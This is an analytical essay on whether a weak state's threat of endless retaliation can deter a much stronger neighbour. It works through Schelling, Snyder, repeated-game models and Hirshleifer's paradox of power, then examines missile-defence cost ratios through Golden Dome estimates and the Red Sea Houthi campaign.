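# Whether the threat of indefinite retaliation deters a far stronger adversary

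## What is threatened, and why it might deter

Suppose a country of five million people has a neighbour of a hundred million that wants one of its ports. Both governments know that if the neighbour invades, its army will win in a few weeks. The smaller country cannot prevent this, but it can warn that if the neighbour takes the port, its people will keep attacking the neighbour's garrison, ships and power lines for as long as any of them can, and that the neighbour will have to either bear the damage or pay for guards for ever.

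The weaker side threatens indefinite retaliation, meaning harm in return for an attack, with no end date. It would lose any open war, so its threat cannot rest on the prospect of winning. Whether the threat can still deter a far stronger side is a question for deterrence theory, which developed during the Cold War, mostly with nuclear weapons in mind. Most of the theory's vocabulary also applies to weaker sides without nuclear weapons, but some of its conclusions do not.

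### The power to hurt

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two uses of armed force. The first is to take and hold, as when an army seizes a port, repels a landing or disarms an enemy. Schelling called this brute force, and how far it succeeds depends on the opponent's strength. The second is to hurt. Hurting captures nothing itself, but it is useful because of what the victim will do to avoid more of it, so Schelling counted the power to hurt as a kind of bargaining power.

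The difference matters a great deal when the sides are unequal. A small army is worth little against a large one, which can block or defeat it. But the neighbour's ability to flatten the small country's cities does not, in itself, repair the neighbour's damaged power lines, though it may make the small country afraid to attack them, which is a separate problem. Doing harm also takes little effort. Schelling remarked in his preface to *Arms and Influence* that a delinquent with a box of matches can take an hour to burn down a house that took several man-years to build.

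Schelling thought that in the great wars of the century before 1945, a side mostly had to win before it could hurt the enemy nation decisively, because armies shielded the people behind them. Nuclear weapons ended that protection, and he was writing about them when he said that victory is no longer a prerequisite for hurting the enemy. But he also gave cases that did not involve nuclear weapons. The Jews in Palestine in the late 1940s could not expel the British, but through terrorism they caused enough fear and frustration to influence the decision to leave. On Cyprus, Greeks and Turks could hurt each other indefinitely, though neither could take what it wanted. In Algeria, the French army kept trying to turn the war into a contest of strength but could not, because the nationalists lived next to their victims and no army could shield the victims from them.

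In these places, the weaker side had access. The power to hurt achieves little without access or enough capacity, as other examples in the same chapter show. The Confederacy hoped to destroy enough Union territory to bargain for its independence, but it lacked the means. Germany's V-2 rocket was almost purely a weapon for inflicting pain, but it never had a payload that made it worth firing. The small country with the port is better placed than either, because the neighbour must keep a garrison where the small country can attack it. It would be worse placed if the neighbour only wanted to bomb a target and leave.

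### Deterrence, punishment, denial and compellence

Deterrence is getting another party not to act by making it expect more loss than gain from acting. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* summarises the work of the strategist Glenn Snyder, who distinguished deterrence, which works on an enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces its capability. Snyder also divided deterrence into deterrence by denial, which makes an attack look likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm in return without affecting whether the attack succeeds.

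The small country has little or no ability to deter by denial, which means preventing its neighbour from getting what it wants. But Snyder acknowledged that no absolutely sharp line separates denial from punishment. If saboteurs wreck the port's cranes, for example, they hurt the neighbour and also deprive it of a working port. When a state wants land or people in order to use them, a long resistance can both punish it and slowly deny it that use.

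Following Snyder, Yamashita considers the deterring side generally less likely to respond under punishment than under denial, because it may hesitate to inflict huge damage on an enemy that can do the same in return. The expected damage is higher under punishment, though harder to estimate, and with nuclear weapons it makes up for the lower probability of a response. A weaker side that threatens sabotage and ambush also has every reason to fear reprisals, but the damage it can do in any one year is modest, so the total can become large only if the attacks continue for a long time.

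Deterrence means threatening to punish an opponent if it acts, so that it refrains. In the chapter *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling coined the word compellence for threats meant to make an opponent do, stop or undo something. Compellence often requires the punishment to continue until the opponent complies, so the punisher must also be able to endure it for that long. Before the invasion, the threat of indefinite retaliation is a deterrent, and the small country need only wait. Once the port has fallen, carrying out the threat means either a campaign to make the neighbour leave, which is compellence and harder, or revenge.

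A threat also depends on credibility and assurance. Credibility is how far the threatened side believes the other would carry out the threat. McCallion (2025), in *Grand strategy*, a primer from the American think tank Defense Priorities, divides it into perceived capability and perceived will, and a threat can fail for lack of either. Assurance is the promise, believed by the threatened side, that it will escape the harm if it refrains. In Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it carries the implicit promise "And if you stop I won't," because someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

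The threat also needs a recognisable trigger, and a determined opponent will look for ways around it, such as moving in small steps. Schelling's example was a child told not to go in the water, who first sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades. A neighbour that wants the port might begin with a customs dispute, then impose a blockade that harms nobody on the first day, then send in inspectors. A government that has promised endless war if invaded may find that no single step looks enough like an invasion.

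### When an attack pays

Suppose the neighbour's government compares what it expects to gain with what it expects to pay. Let *G* be the gain, *F* the cost of the fighting, *H* the total harm afterwards if the small country retaliates, and *p* the chance that it does. The neighbour refrains when

*G* < *F* + *pH*

A far stronger side wins quickly and cheaply, so *F* is small and nearly all the deterring has to come from *pH*.

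An example with invented figures shows how this works (own arithmetic). The port is worth 100 to the neighbour, and it would lose 20 in the war. If it expects no retaliation, it gains 80 by attacking, so it attacks. Now suppose retaliation would inflict losses of 120 over the years, and the neighbour thinks the chance of it is 90 percent. Its expected losses are 20 + 108 = 128, which is 28 more than the port is worth, so it doesn't attack. If it thinks the chance is only 50 percent, its expected losses fall to 80 and it again gains by attacking. It breaks even when the chance is two-thirds.

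The best-known formula gives a different answer. Yamashita reproduces a condition that the political scientist Alexander George worked out: *p*(*C* + *R*) > (1 − *p*)*B*, where *p* is the chance of a response, *C* the cost to the aggressor, *R* the damage it risks and *B* the benefit. Because *B* is multiplied by 1 − *p*, the aggressor gets the benefit only when no response comes. That fits denial, where the response defeats the attack, but not the port example, where the neighbour keeps the port while the sabotage continues. With the same figures, the neighbour is deterred under George's condition at any chance of a response above 42 percent, when the true threshold is 67, so the formula overstates how well the weaker side can deter by threatening punishment.

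The neighbour can also spend money to stop the harm. If guards and repairs costing 70 would end the sabotage altogether, the neighbour pays at most 20 + 70 = 90 and is still 10 ahead, however severe the threat. So *H* can never add more to the neighbour's costs than the price of blocking the sabotage.

Deterrence also depends on assuring the neighbour that it will be safe if it holds back. The condition above assumes that restraint brings no harm. Suppose the neighbour sees a 30 percent chance of the full campaign of sabotage even if it leaves the port alone, perhaps because the small country shelters armed groups that its government does not control. Its expected loss from restraint is then 36, compared with 28 from attacking at the original 90 percent chance of retaliation. It therefore attacks, even though the threat is as credible as before.

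The condition does not depend on which side would suffer more. Schelling's example in *The Art of Commitment* is Hungary in 1956, where the Western powers stayed out when Soviet forces crushed the uprising. He argued that they stayed out because Hungary did not seem worth the risk, not because they believed that the Soviet Union was stronger or that a war would hurt them more than the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union was not a weak state, so the case supports the form of the condition but leaves open whether a small country can ever meet it.

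### Three senses of "unlimited"

People who call such a threat unlimited may mean that it has no end date, that it has no ceiling on severity, or that nothing the other side does will make it stop. The argument here is about threats with no end date, so a few ambushes a year, continued forever, would qualify.

The condition above adds up all the harm, so it does not separate severity from duration. Six units of harm a year for twenty years and a single blow of 120 give the same *H*, at least for a government that weighs later losses as heavily as earlier ones. Schelling came close to combining severe and prolonged harm when he imagined a nuclear war in which only one bomb could fall each day, and thought it would look something like guerrilla warfare on a massive scale. But slow harm gives the victim time to build defences or strike at the source, and the punisher may tire. A single devastating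 blow, which is what small nuclear forces threaten, avoids those difficulties but has others.

A threat to retaliate with no end date can still have a stopping condition, though "for ever" seems to rule one out. "We will fight until you give the port back" has a stopping condition but no end date, while "We will fight whatever you do" has neither. Both threats take effect only if the neighbour attacks, so both can deter. Under the first, the neighbour can take the port, see whether the retaliation is real, and hand the port back if it is, which limits its losses. The second removes that way out, so it ought to deter more strongly if the neighbour believes it. Once the neighbour has attacked, however, the second threat gives it no reason to leave.

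(Schelling also called deterrence "indefinite in its timing", but he meant the trigger. A minefield waits for as long as nobody crosses it. How long the punishment lasts is another question.)

### The argument in five premises

The case that such a threat deters a far stronger side needs the following.

1. **The weaker side keeps some power to hurt after the attack.** It does not if the attack, or the occupation that follows, destroys its means or cuts it off from everything the stronger side values.
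2. **The lasting harm, or the lasting cost of blocking it, exceeds the gain.** A cheap and effective defence would make this false, and so would a large enough prize.
3. **The weaker side would carry on.** It would not if, with the war lost, its people came to prefer a bearable peace to the reprisals that more resistance would bring.
4. **Refraining is the stronger side's cheapest way to avoid the harm.** This fails if the stronger side can remove the source of the harm for less than it gives up by holding back, or if the harm will come anyway.
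5. **The stronger side sees all this and acts on it.** It does not if its leaders misjudge the weaker side, or if the harm falls on people whose suffering does not move them.

The first and third premises together determine what *p* should be. The second compares *H* with *G* minus the losses from the fighting. The fourth addresses a gap in the simple condition, which compares attack only with restraint, although a stronger side may have other options. Schelling recalls the early war creed of the Mongols, which held that the vanquished can never be friends of the victors and so must die for the victors' safety. A ruler who reasons like that sees a promise of endless resistance as a reason to kill everyone who might resist.

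The fifth premise is easy to take for granted. Harm has to reach whoever decides, in a form that matters to them. During the raids of 1940, the bombs were pure violence to the people of London. On Schelling's account, they were a cause of inefficiency to Churchill because they made workers late, and fear of a few casualties was not going to coerce his decisions.

The five premises are not independent. For example, a people with more means left after the invasion has more reason to go on fighting. Someone who treated them as independent and gave each an 80 percent chance would put the chance that all five hold at about 33 percent (own arithmetic). The premises also differ in kind, because deterrence depends on what the stronger side believes. If it wrongly believes the first three, it still refrains and the bluff works. If the first four are true but its leaders fail to see it, the war comes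 anyway, and the small country must decide whether to carry out its threat.

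## How much a threat without end weighs with the stronger side

In the port example, the neighbour held back because it expected retaliation to inflict losses of 120 over the years, equivalent to six a year for twenty years. But few governments mind a loss twenty years away as much as a loss today. A party's discount rate is the rate at which it marks down gains and losses for each year of delay. At 4 percent, a loss of six counts as 5.8 if it comes in one year and 2.7 if it comes in twenty, and the twenty years of losses total about 82 (own arithmetic). With a 90 percent chance of retaliation and a loss of 20 from the fighting, the neighbour's expected losses are then 93, less than the port's value of 100, so it attacks.

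The small country can respond by dropping the end date. If the sabotage never stops, the total rises from 82 to 150, and the neighbour holds back again. An endless loss would outweigh any finite prize if the neighbour gave every year equal weight. But at any constant discount rate above zero, the weight given to later years shrinks fast enough that even an endless loss has a finite total, here 150.

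### The present value of endless harm

Let *m* be the yearly loss and *r* the discount rate. A constant loss that never ends then has a present value of *m*/*r*. In practice two other things reduce it. The retaliation may die out, because the neighbour captures the fighters or because their children lose interest, so let *q* be the chance of that in any year. The neighbour may also learn to block the harm more cheaply, so let *f* be the yearly fall in the cost of blocking it. Each of these works like an addition to the discount rate:

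present value of the loss = *m* / (*r* + *q* + *f*)

This is exact if all three rates act continuously, and counting in whole years changes the totals somewhat. If *m* = 10 and only a 4 percent discount rate applies, the loss is worth 250. If the retaliation also has a 10 percent chance of dying out each year, the loss drops to 71. If the cost of blocking also falls by 20 percent a year, it drops to 29 (own arithmetic). The threat still has no end date, but it has lost almost nine-tenths of its weight. It now equals less than three years of harm at full strength, and half of that comes from the first two years.

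Since the neighbour can pay to block the sabotage, *m* is the smaller of the harm itself and the cost of blocking it. If guards costing 10 a year would stop damage of 25, *m* is 10, and the small country can raise it only by finding kinds of harm that are more expensive to block. If the damage were only 6 a year, the neighbour would put up with it and *m* would be 6. Cheaper guards would make no difference until their cost had fallen from 10 to 6, which at 20 percent a year takes between two and three years. (A real government would probably guard some things and bear the damage to others, in which case *m* is the total for the cheapest mix.)

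### When the gain lasts too

So far the prize has been a lump sum, but a port brings in revenue every year. If it yields *y* a year for as long as the neighbour holds it, its present value is *y*/*r*. If *y* is 3, less than a third of the initial yearly loss, the outcome depends on how patient the neighbour is (own arithmetic). This leaves out the cost of the fighting and any doubt about whether the small country retaliates.

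| Discount rate | Value of the lasting gain | Value of the fading loss | Does the attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 75 | 29 | Yes |
| 10% | 30 | 25 | Yes |
| 20% | 15 | 20 | No |
| 30% | 10 | 17 | No |

The two columns are equal at a discount rate of about 13 percent. Below that rate the neighbour attacks, and above it the threat works. Patience therefore makes attacking more attractive when the gain outlasts the punishment. The retaliation fades at 30 percent a year, so the loss can never exceed 33, while the value of the port grows without limit as the discount rate approaches zero. The small country would be wrong to assume that a neighbour which plans in generations is especially afraid of a war that lasts for generations.

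This result depends on the gain lasting longer than the harm. If the retaliation never faded, the neighbour would gain 3 a year and lose 10 a year, so the threat would deter it at every discount rate. The port may also lose value over time, for instance because trade moves elsewhere. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a fall of a little over 6 percent a year in the port's yield would be enough to make the attack a net loss again. If an attacker wants gold to carry away rather than land to keep, its gain comes all at once, and a more patient attacker is then easier to deter.

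A neighbour can also wait to attack, which helps if its police and engineers improve in peacetime too, making guarding cheaper. On that assumption, at a discount rate of 30 percent, an attack today loses money, with a gain of 10 against a cost of 17. Between two and three years from now, the cost of guarding will have fallen by 40 percent, and from then on the attack pays. Even a neighbour with a 4 percent rate, which would gain by attacking at once, does better by waiting about four years (own arithmetic). The threat may therefore only postpone the attack.

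The small country would like the neighbour to promise now to leave the port alone later, but nothing holds the neighbour to that promise once guards are cheap. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal good for both sides fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it. The political scientist Robert Powell treats preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later, as the same kind of problem. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), he argued that studies of war had paid too much attention to poor information and that this focus explains prolonged conflict poorly.

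### Grim trigger

Game theorists call the threat to punish forever after a single breach "grim trigger". They study it in repeated games, in which the same players face the same choices year after year. The mathematician Robert Aumann, who shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics with Schelling, described one such game in his prize lecture, *War and Peace* (Aumann, 2005). Each year, Rowena chooses between an even division, which gives her and Colin 10 each, and a greedy one, which gives her 100 and Colin 1. At the same time, Colin chooses whether to punish her, which leaves them both with nothing.

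If they play once, Rowena takes the 100, and Colin lets her because he would rather have 1 than 0. If they play every year, Colin can threaten to punish her forever once she takes the 100. Taking it brings her 90 more than sharing would that year, but the punishment costs her 10 every year afterward. Aumann pointed out that the threat fails if a dollar next year is worth less than 90 cents to her today, because all her future losses together are then worth less than 90 to her today.

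The general condition needs three payoffs. The stronger side gets *c* in each year of peace, *d* in the year it attacks, and *p* in each later year, while the other side punishes it. (Here *p* is a payoff. In the condition for when an attack pays, it was the chance of retaliation.) The discount factor δ is what one unit next year is worth now, or 1/(1 + *r*). Peace for ever is worth *c*/(1 − δ), and attacking is worth *d* + δ*p*/(1 − δ). The stronger side does at least as well by refraining when

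δ ≥ (*d* − *c*) / (*d* − *p*)

For Rowena, the minimum discount factor is (100 − 10)/(100 − 0) = 0.9, which matches Aumann's 90 cents. Equivalently, the discount rate *r* must be no more than (*c* − *p*)/(*d* − *c*), the yearly loss from punishment divided by the one-off gain.

Suppose an attack brings 30 in its first year and peace brings 10 a year. If punishment holds the attacker to 8 a year afterwards, it loses 2 a year in return for a gain of 20, and the threat works at discount rates up to 10 percent. If punishment holds it only to 9.9, the threat works at rates up to 0.5 percent, which requires more patience than most governments have shown. If punishment leaves it 10 a year or more, the threat fails however patient the attacker is, because it gains the extra 20 and does at least as well afterwards as it did before (own arithmetic).

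Aumann concluded that peace requires patience, since players who are too eager for immediate results will ignore later punishment. The opposite happened with the port. In his game the gain comes at once and the punishment stays the same for ever, but the neighbour collects revenue from the port every year while the sabotage fades.

The two cases fit the same scheme if *p* includes what the attacker keeps earning from its conquest. The neighbour's payoff under punishment is then its peacetime payoff plus the port's yearly yield minus the yearly loss, or *c* + *y* − *m*. With *c* = 10 and *y* = 3, a yearly loss of 5 gives the payoff of 8 used above, and a loss of 3.1 gives 9.9. If the loss starts at 10 and the cost of blocking falls by 20 percent a year, the loss drops below 3 within about six years (own arithmetic). After that, the neighbour is better off under endless retaliation than in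 peace, and a patient government gives those later years great weight.

### The minmax value and the folk theorem

The weaker side can push *p* no lower than the stronger side's minmax value. Xu (2025), in *ECON 6110, Microeconomic Theory III Section 8*, a set of course notes, defines this as the lowest payoff to which an opponent can hold a player who responds correctly. For each action the small country could take, the neighbour has a best reply, which might be to guard the port, put up with the damage or go home. The neighbour's minmax value is the lowest payoff it gets from these best replies. Because this value already accounts for the neighbour's best way of limiting its losses, it is usually well above what the neighbour would get if it just stood there under the small country's worst attack.

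Although Colin is the poorer player, he has the power to cancel the division whatever Rowena does, so her minmax value is zero. If he could destroy only half of a greedy share, she would keep 50 a year under punishment, compared with 10 from sharing, and no threat of his would restrain her (own arithmetic). A far stronger state that stands to lose a small part of its income is much closer to this second case than to Aumann's.

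The minmax value also sets the limits of the folk theorem, which concerns equilibria, in which each player does the best it can given what the other does. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) showed in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that with two players who discount the future, any achievable payoffs that give each more than its minmax value can arise in equilibrium if both are patient enough. Their result covers threats that a player would have reason to carry out. Colin's simple threat is not one of these, as Aumann admitted, because once Rowena has been greedy, it is not in Colin's interest to punish her for ever. Manea (2016) notes in *Repeated Games*, lecture slides from MIT, that holding a player down to its minmax value may hurt the punishers too, so they need an incentive to do it.

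Under the theorem, enough patience makes peace possible only if peace gives the neighbour more than its minmax value. If the neighbour can guard the port so easily that it prefers occupation under sabotage to peace, it will not stay at home in any equilibrium of the repeated game, however patient the two sides are.

Even where peace is possible, the theorem also allows other equilibria, including one in which patient players sustain an arrangement where the small country pays tribute every year because it fears something worse. If the neighbour's minmax value is 9.9 and peace gives it 10, peace is close to the worst equilibrium outcome for the neighbour.

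### How growing strength raises the payoff under punishment

A stronger neighbour can bear the punishment more easily. It can bury its power lines, repair damage faster, buy from suppliers outside the small country's reach and watch the port with fewer people. Each of these reduces *m* and so raises *p*. A stronger army also wins the port faster and with smaller losses, which raises *d*. If *d* goes from 30 to 50 while *p* stays at 8, the threat works only at discount rates up to 5 percent, half the earlier limit (own arithmetic).

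Wealth alone does not have this effect. If a neighbour's income doubles but it still loses 2 a year to sabotage, its payoffs under punishment and in peace rise by the same amount, so the gap between them does not change. It may even have more to lose, because a richer country has more power lines and ships to attack. The effect depends on whether its ability to block harm grows faster than the number of things it has to protect.

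The value of peace can fall too, because peace between armed states costs money every year. *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (Powell 1993) models two states that must continually decide how much to spend on arms rather than on the things they want for their own sake, and whether to attack. It sets out conditions under which neither attacks. If the neighbour has to spend 1 a year in peacetime guarding against the small country, *c* drops from 10 to 9. With *d* at 30 and *p* at 8, the highest discount rate at which the threat works then falls from 10 percent to just under 5 (own arithmetic). The small country therefore weakens its own deterrent if its preparations for endless resistance alarm the neighbour into paying for guards before any war.

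### Whether the weaker side fights harder

All of this may underrate the weaker side, because its effort is not fixed. The American economist Jack Hirshleifer observed that poorer or smaller contestants often gain ground on richer ones, and called this the paradox of power. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) explains that the poorer side has good reason to fight harder and puts a larger share of its resources into the conflict. The richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough, meaning that an advantage in effort produces a large enough advantage in results.

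*The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022) reconstructs the model in code. In the model, each side divides a fixed stock of resources between producing and fighting. Both sides' production goes into a joint income, and the fighting determines how they share it. A side with few resources gives up little production by fighting, and most of what it can win is the other side's output.

Suppose one side has resources of 100 and the other has 10, and their production adds up to a shared income that they divide in proportion to fighting effort. The poorer side does best to put all 10 into fighting, while the richer puts in about 23 of its 100. The richer side ends up with 54 and the poorer with 23, so the ten-to-one ratio narrows to little more than two to one. If conflict is far more decisive, with shares proportional to the fourth power of effort, the poorer side still puts everything into fighting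 but gets about 5 against the richer side's 75, and the ratio widens to fifteen to one. The ratio starts to widen instead of narrow when the power is about three (own arithmetic).

Sabotage is arguably the less decisive sort of conflict, because doubling the guards at a port does not make it twice as safe if saboteurs need only one unwatched crane. The small country may also fight harder than the difference in resources alone would predict, because its independence is at stake, while the neighbour risks only a port.

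The rest of Hirshleifer's set-up may not fit. In his model, all income is open to capture, including everything the richer side produces, but the small country can only damage some of its neighbour's income. That affects how long it can keep fighting. In the example, the poorer side produces nothing and lives on the 23 it wins, but saboteurs who win nothing have to feed themselves, so some of the 10 must go into production every year.

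The rule for dividing the income also favours resistance. A side that puts in no effort gets nothing, however little the other side commits, so giving up is never sensible. But if the neighbour needs dockworkers and pays them, a population that stops fighting keeps some income, so it has less reason to put everything into resistance.

Skill and technology matter in a different way from wealth. If shares are again proportional to effort, but each unit of the richer side's effort counts ten times as much, the poorer side still puts in all 10 but gets 9 instead of 23. The richer side puts only 9 into fighting, down from 23 (own arithmetic). The poorer side is just as determined, but it gains less and forces its opponent to divert less to fighting.

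Fighting harder helps the small country most while the neighbour is still absorbing the damage, because extra effort then adds directly to *m*. It can also help by prolonging the campaign, which lowers *q*. Once the neighbour loses less by blocking the attacks than by absorbing them, extra effort adds nothing to its losses.

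## What it costs to keep up a defence without end

The port example took the price of guards as given. In practice, that price depends on what the small country attacks with and what the neighbour needs to stop it. Military planners measure this with the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender must spend to cancel one unit of the attacker's spending. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the example of a $1 million missile that takes a $10 million interceptor to stop, a ratio of ten to one in the attacker's favour. The paper argues that AI could make interceptors much cheaper.

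If the weaker side spends *w* a year on weapons and the defender must spend *k* dollars to counter each dollar of that, the defender's annual bill is *kw*, whatever the size of its economy. At a ratio of ten to one, $1 billion of drones a year forces the defender to spend $10 billion. At one to ten, the weaker side has to spend $1 billion to cost its enemy $100 million, and it will probably run out of money first. So whether the weaker side can keep up the pressure depends on the ratio rather than on total wealth.

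A rich enough defender can bear a bad cost ratio, because the spending is a small share of its output. If the defender's economy is *Y* and the attacker's is *y*, the defender gives up a larger share of its output than the attacker only when *k* is greater than *Y*/*y*. Suppose the neighbour's economy is twenty times the small country's, and the neighbour must spend ten times what the small country spends (*k* = 10). If the small country spends 4 percent of its output on sabotage, the neighbour has to spend 2 percent of its own, about what many states spend on their whole armed forces. If the neighbour's economy is a thousand times larger, the same campaign costs it 0.04 percent (own arithmetic).

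The attacker can also change weapons. The US Congressional Budget Office's *National Cruise Missile Defense* pointed out that America's adversaries have alternatives to cruise missiles, from truck bombs to ballistic missiles, which may be cheaper, easier to use and more damaging. A defender may therefore spend heavily to block one kind of attack and then face another.

### Defending the United States against missiles

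Golden Dome, the missile shield that Donald Trump ordered in January 2025, would be unusually expensive. CBO estimated in May 2026 that a system with roughly the capabilities in his order would cost about $1.2 trillion to develop, deploy and operate for 20 years. Interceptors in orbit account for about 60 percent of that. They would hit intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in the first three to five minutes of flight, while the missiles' engines are still burning.

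An interceptor has to orbit low to reach a missile in time, and it spends most of each orbit out of range. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) estimate that the United States would need 7,800 satellites to engage ten missiles launched together, with perhaps two shots at each. The satellites would cost $22 million each on average, and atmospheric drag would bring them down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000. CBO assumed an attack by a regional adversary, and it acknowledged that Russia or China could overwhelm the system with their current forces.

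On these figures the space layer costs $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile it can engage at once. Even if the adversary paid $100 million per missile, the ratio would be over 700 to one (own arithmetic). That probably overstates the cost of countering an eleventh missile, because expanding the system would not mean paying for its development again. But Harrison (2025) also found in *Golden Dome is a Trillion Dollar Gambit* that a space-based defence needs roughly 1,000 orbiting interceptors for every missile in a salvo, compared with two to four for a ground-based defence. Ground-based interceptors are much better value, though today's have to find the warhead after the missile has released it, possibly among decoys.

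The attacker can make the ratio worse for the defender with modest changes to its missiles. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) consider a North Korean base that they think can hold four launchers. They calculate that covering those launchers would take over 5,000 orbiting interceptors if the missiles burned for only 100 seconds, even with a fairly quick decision to fire. They cite the physicist Richard Garwin's estimate that such a missile would need to be only 5 percent heavier than a slower-burning one. The attacker can also shoot at the orbiting interceptors. A 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, put the ratio at about 40 to one in favour of small ground-launched weapons against undefended interceptors, although Stein and colleagues think the Russian and Chinese versions are much more expensive than the study assumed.

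These sums look smaller next to American output, which this report takes to be $31 trillion a year. The official estimate comes from General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome programme. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, he wants to begin with defences against a strike on the country's leaders or a limited attack by a rogue state. CBO's earlier estimate, reported in Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Could Cost $3.6 Trillion* (2025), covered only space interceptors. This report calculated the yearly averages and shares itself.

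| Estimate | Attack assumed | Total cost | Yearly average | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guetlein, 2026 | Strike on leaders or limited rogue attack first | $185 billion, about 10 years | $19 billion | 0.06% |
| CBO, 2025 | One or two ICBMs | Up to $542 billion, 20 years | $27 billion | 0.09% |
| CBO, 2026 | Ten ICBMs at once, for the space layer | $1.19 trillion, 20 years | $60 billion | 0.19% |
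| Harrison, cheapest | Drones, cruise missiles and aircraft | $252 billion, 20 years | $13 billion | 0.04% |
| Harrison, mainly ground-based | Long-range missiles | $406 billion, 20 years | $20 billion | 0.07% |
| Harrison, mainly in space | Long-range missiles, with worldwide cover | $2.4 trillion, 20 years | $120 billion | 0.39% |
| Harrison, most ambitious | Salvos of hundreds of missiles and other threats | $3.6 trillion, 20 years | $180 billion | 0.58% |

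These estimates are for different systems, so the gaps between them do not show that anyone has miscalculated. Guetlein responded that CBO "is not estimating what I'm building", as quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. Harrison thinks even his most ambitious version would fall short of a nearly impenetrable shield.

The cost would show in the defence budget long before it showed in the economy. CBO's *Defense and National Security* gives the Defense Department's request for 2026 as $961 billion, so $60 billion a year would be about 6 percent of it.

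### Cheap weapons in the Red Sea

In November 2023 the Houthis, the movement that governs north-western Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea. They said they would continue until Israel ended its war in Gaza, so the campaign had no fixed end date. American and allied warships shot down many of their drones and missiles.

A common comparison was between a $2,000 drone and a Standard Missile-2 costing about $2 million, a ratio of a thousand to one. Larger drones cost $20,000 or more, which brings the ratio down to a hundred to one or less. However, Yemen's whole economy is less than a thousandth the size of America's, so even at a thousand to one the Houthis spent at least as large a share of output as the United States did (own arithmetic). A captain deciding whether to fire also has to consider what the drone might hit. An expensive missile may be worth its price if it protects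 a $2 billion destroyer with some 300 people aboard.

In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane said that in 15 months the US Navy had fired about 120 Standard Missile-2s, 80 Standard Missile-6s, some other missiles and 160 rounds from its guns. At roughly $2 million and $4 million each, the Standard Missiles cost about $560 million, or under 0.002 percent of American output over the period (own arithmetic). Stocks were a tighter constraint than money. The United States was buying about 125 Standard Missile-6s a year, so it had used nearly eight months' supply on an enemy with almost no navy. American aircraft later began shooting down drones with guided rockets that cost about $30,000 each, which made defence cheaper, at least against slow targets.

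The larger losses were in shipping. Most container lines sent their ships around Africa instead, which added one to two weeks and about $1 million in fuel to a voyage. Egypt's income from the Suez Canal fell from about $10 billion in 2023 to about $4 billion in 2024. Little of the damage fell on the United States, the country most able to bomb the Houthis. In a leaked message from March 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance wrote that 3 percent of American trade went through the canal, compared with 40 percent of Europe's.

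That government did bomb them, from 15 March to 6 May 2025. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets and spent over $1 billion. They lost at least seven Reaper drones, and two fighter jets fell off an aircraft carrier. Oman then announced a ceasefire under which neither side would attack the other. Trump said the Houthis had capitulated, but they said they would keep attacking Israel. In July they sank two merchant ships, the *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C*.

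The United States had secured safety for its own ships but had not reopened the route to others. It stopped bombing after spending about 0.003 percent of its annual output (own arithmetic), so it could have afforded to continue. But the bombing had hurt the Houthis, and they also made a concession, so the ceasefire does not show that they outlasted a superpower. They still held their territory and received weapons from Iran, advantages that an invaded country might lack.

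### Costs outside the defence budget

An interceptor used in one place is unavailable elsewhere, and its price does not include that loss. Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026) quotes CBO's warning that the system's timetable depends on how fast industry can produce interceptors and radars, especially the types that the Iran war had used up or destroyed. Money cannot replace them at once if the factories are already busy. During the 2025 campaign against the Houthis, the United States also moved a second carrier from the Pacific, where it was meant to help deter China. A long campaign also draws commanders' and ministers' attention away from other matters.

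Stein and colleagues considered a system that fires within 15 seconds of a launch. It would need far fewer satellites than one that waits 30 seconds, but it would leave practically no time for a human decision and might shoot at a peaceful space rocket.

Some of the heaviest burdens fall on people at home. American airports screened about 900 million passengers in 2024. If each screening took ten minutes, passengers spent 150 million hours on it, equal to the working year of 75,000 people (own arithmetic), and none of that time appears in a defence budget. The government also collected Americans' phone records in bulk until Congress ended the practice in 2015. The official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 estimated that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of everything that followed.

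It is less clear that such costs help a weaker side bargain. Airport screening continues whether or not anyone is planning another attack, and no particular enemy can offer to end it, so the stronger side would not escape the cost by holding back.

### Leaks that matter and leaks that don't

How much a defence costs depends heavily on how many weapons its owner can allow through. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026) contrasts Israel's defences, which face conventionally armed rockets and missiles, with Golden Dome, which would face nuclear-armed ones. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, can ignore a rocket heading for an empty field. If a few others get through, people may die, but the country carries on.

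Suppose an attacker fires 100 warheads and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. With two interceptors per warhead, the defender should expect four warheads to get through. That may be tolerable if they are conventional, but if they are nuclear, they could destroy four cities. Using four interceptors per warhead doubles the cost and still leaves a 15 percent chance that at least one warhead gets through (own arithmetic). These figures assume that interceptors fail independently, which is optimistic, because a decoy that draws off one interceptor will probably draw off the rest.

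An attack of that size could happen without a full-scale war. A Russian submarine launching without authority could fire 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads, according to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. The article reports that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over some seven decades, and argues that no system has been shown able to stop even one missile or warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

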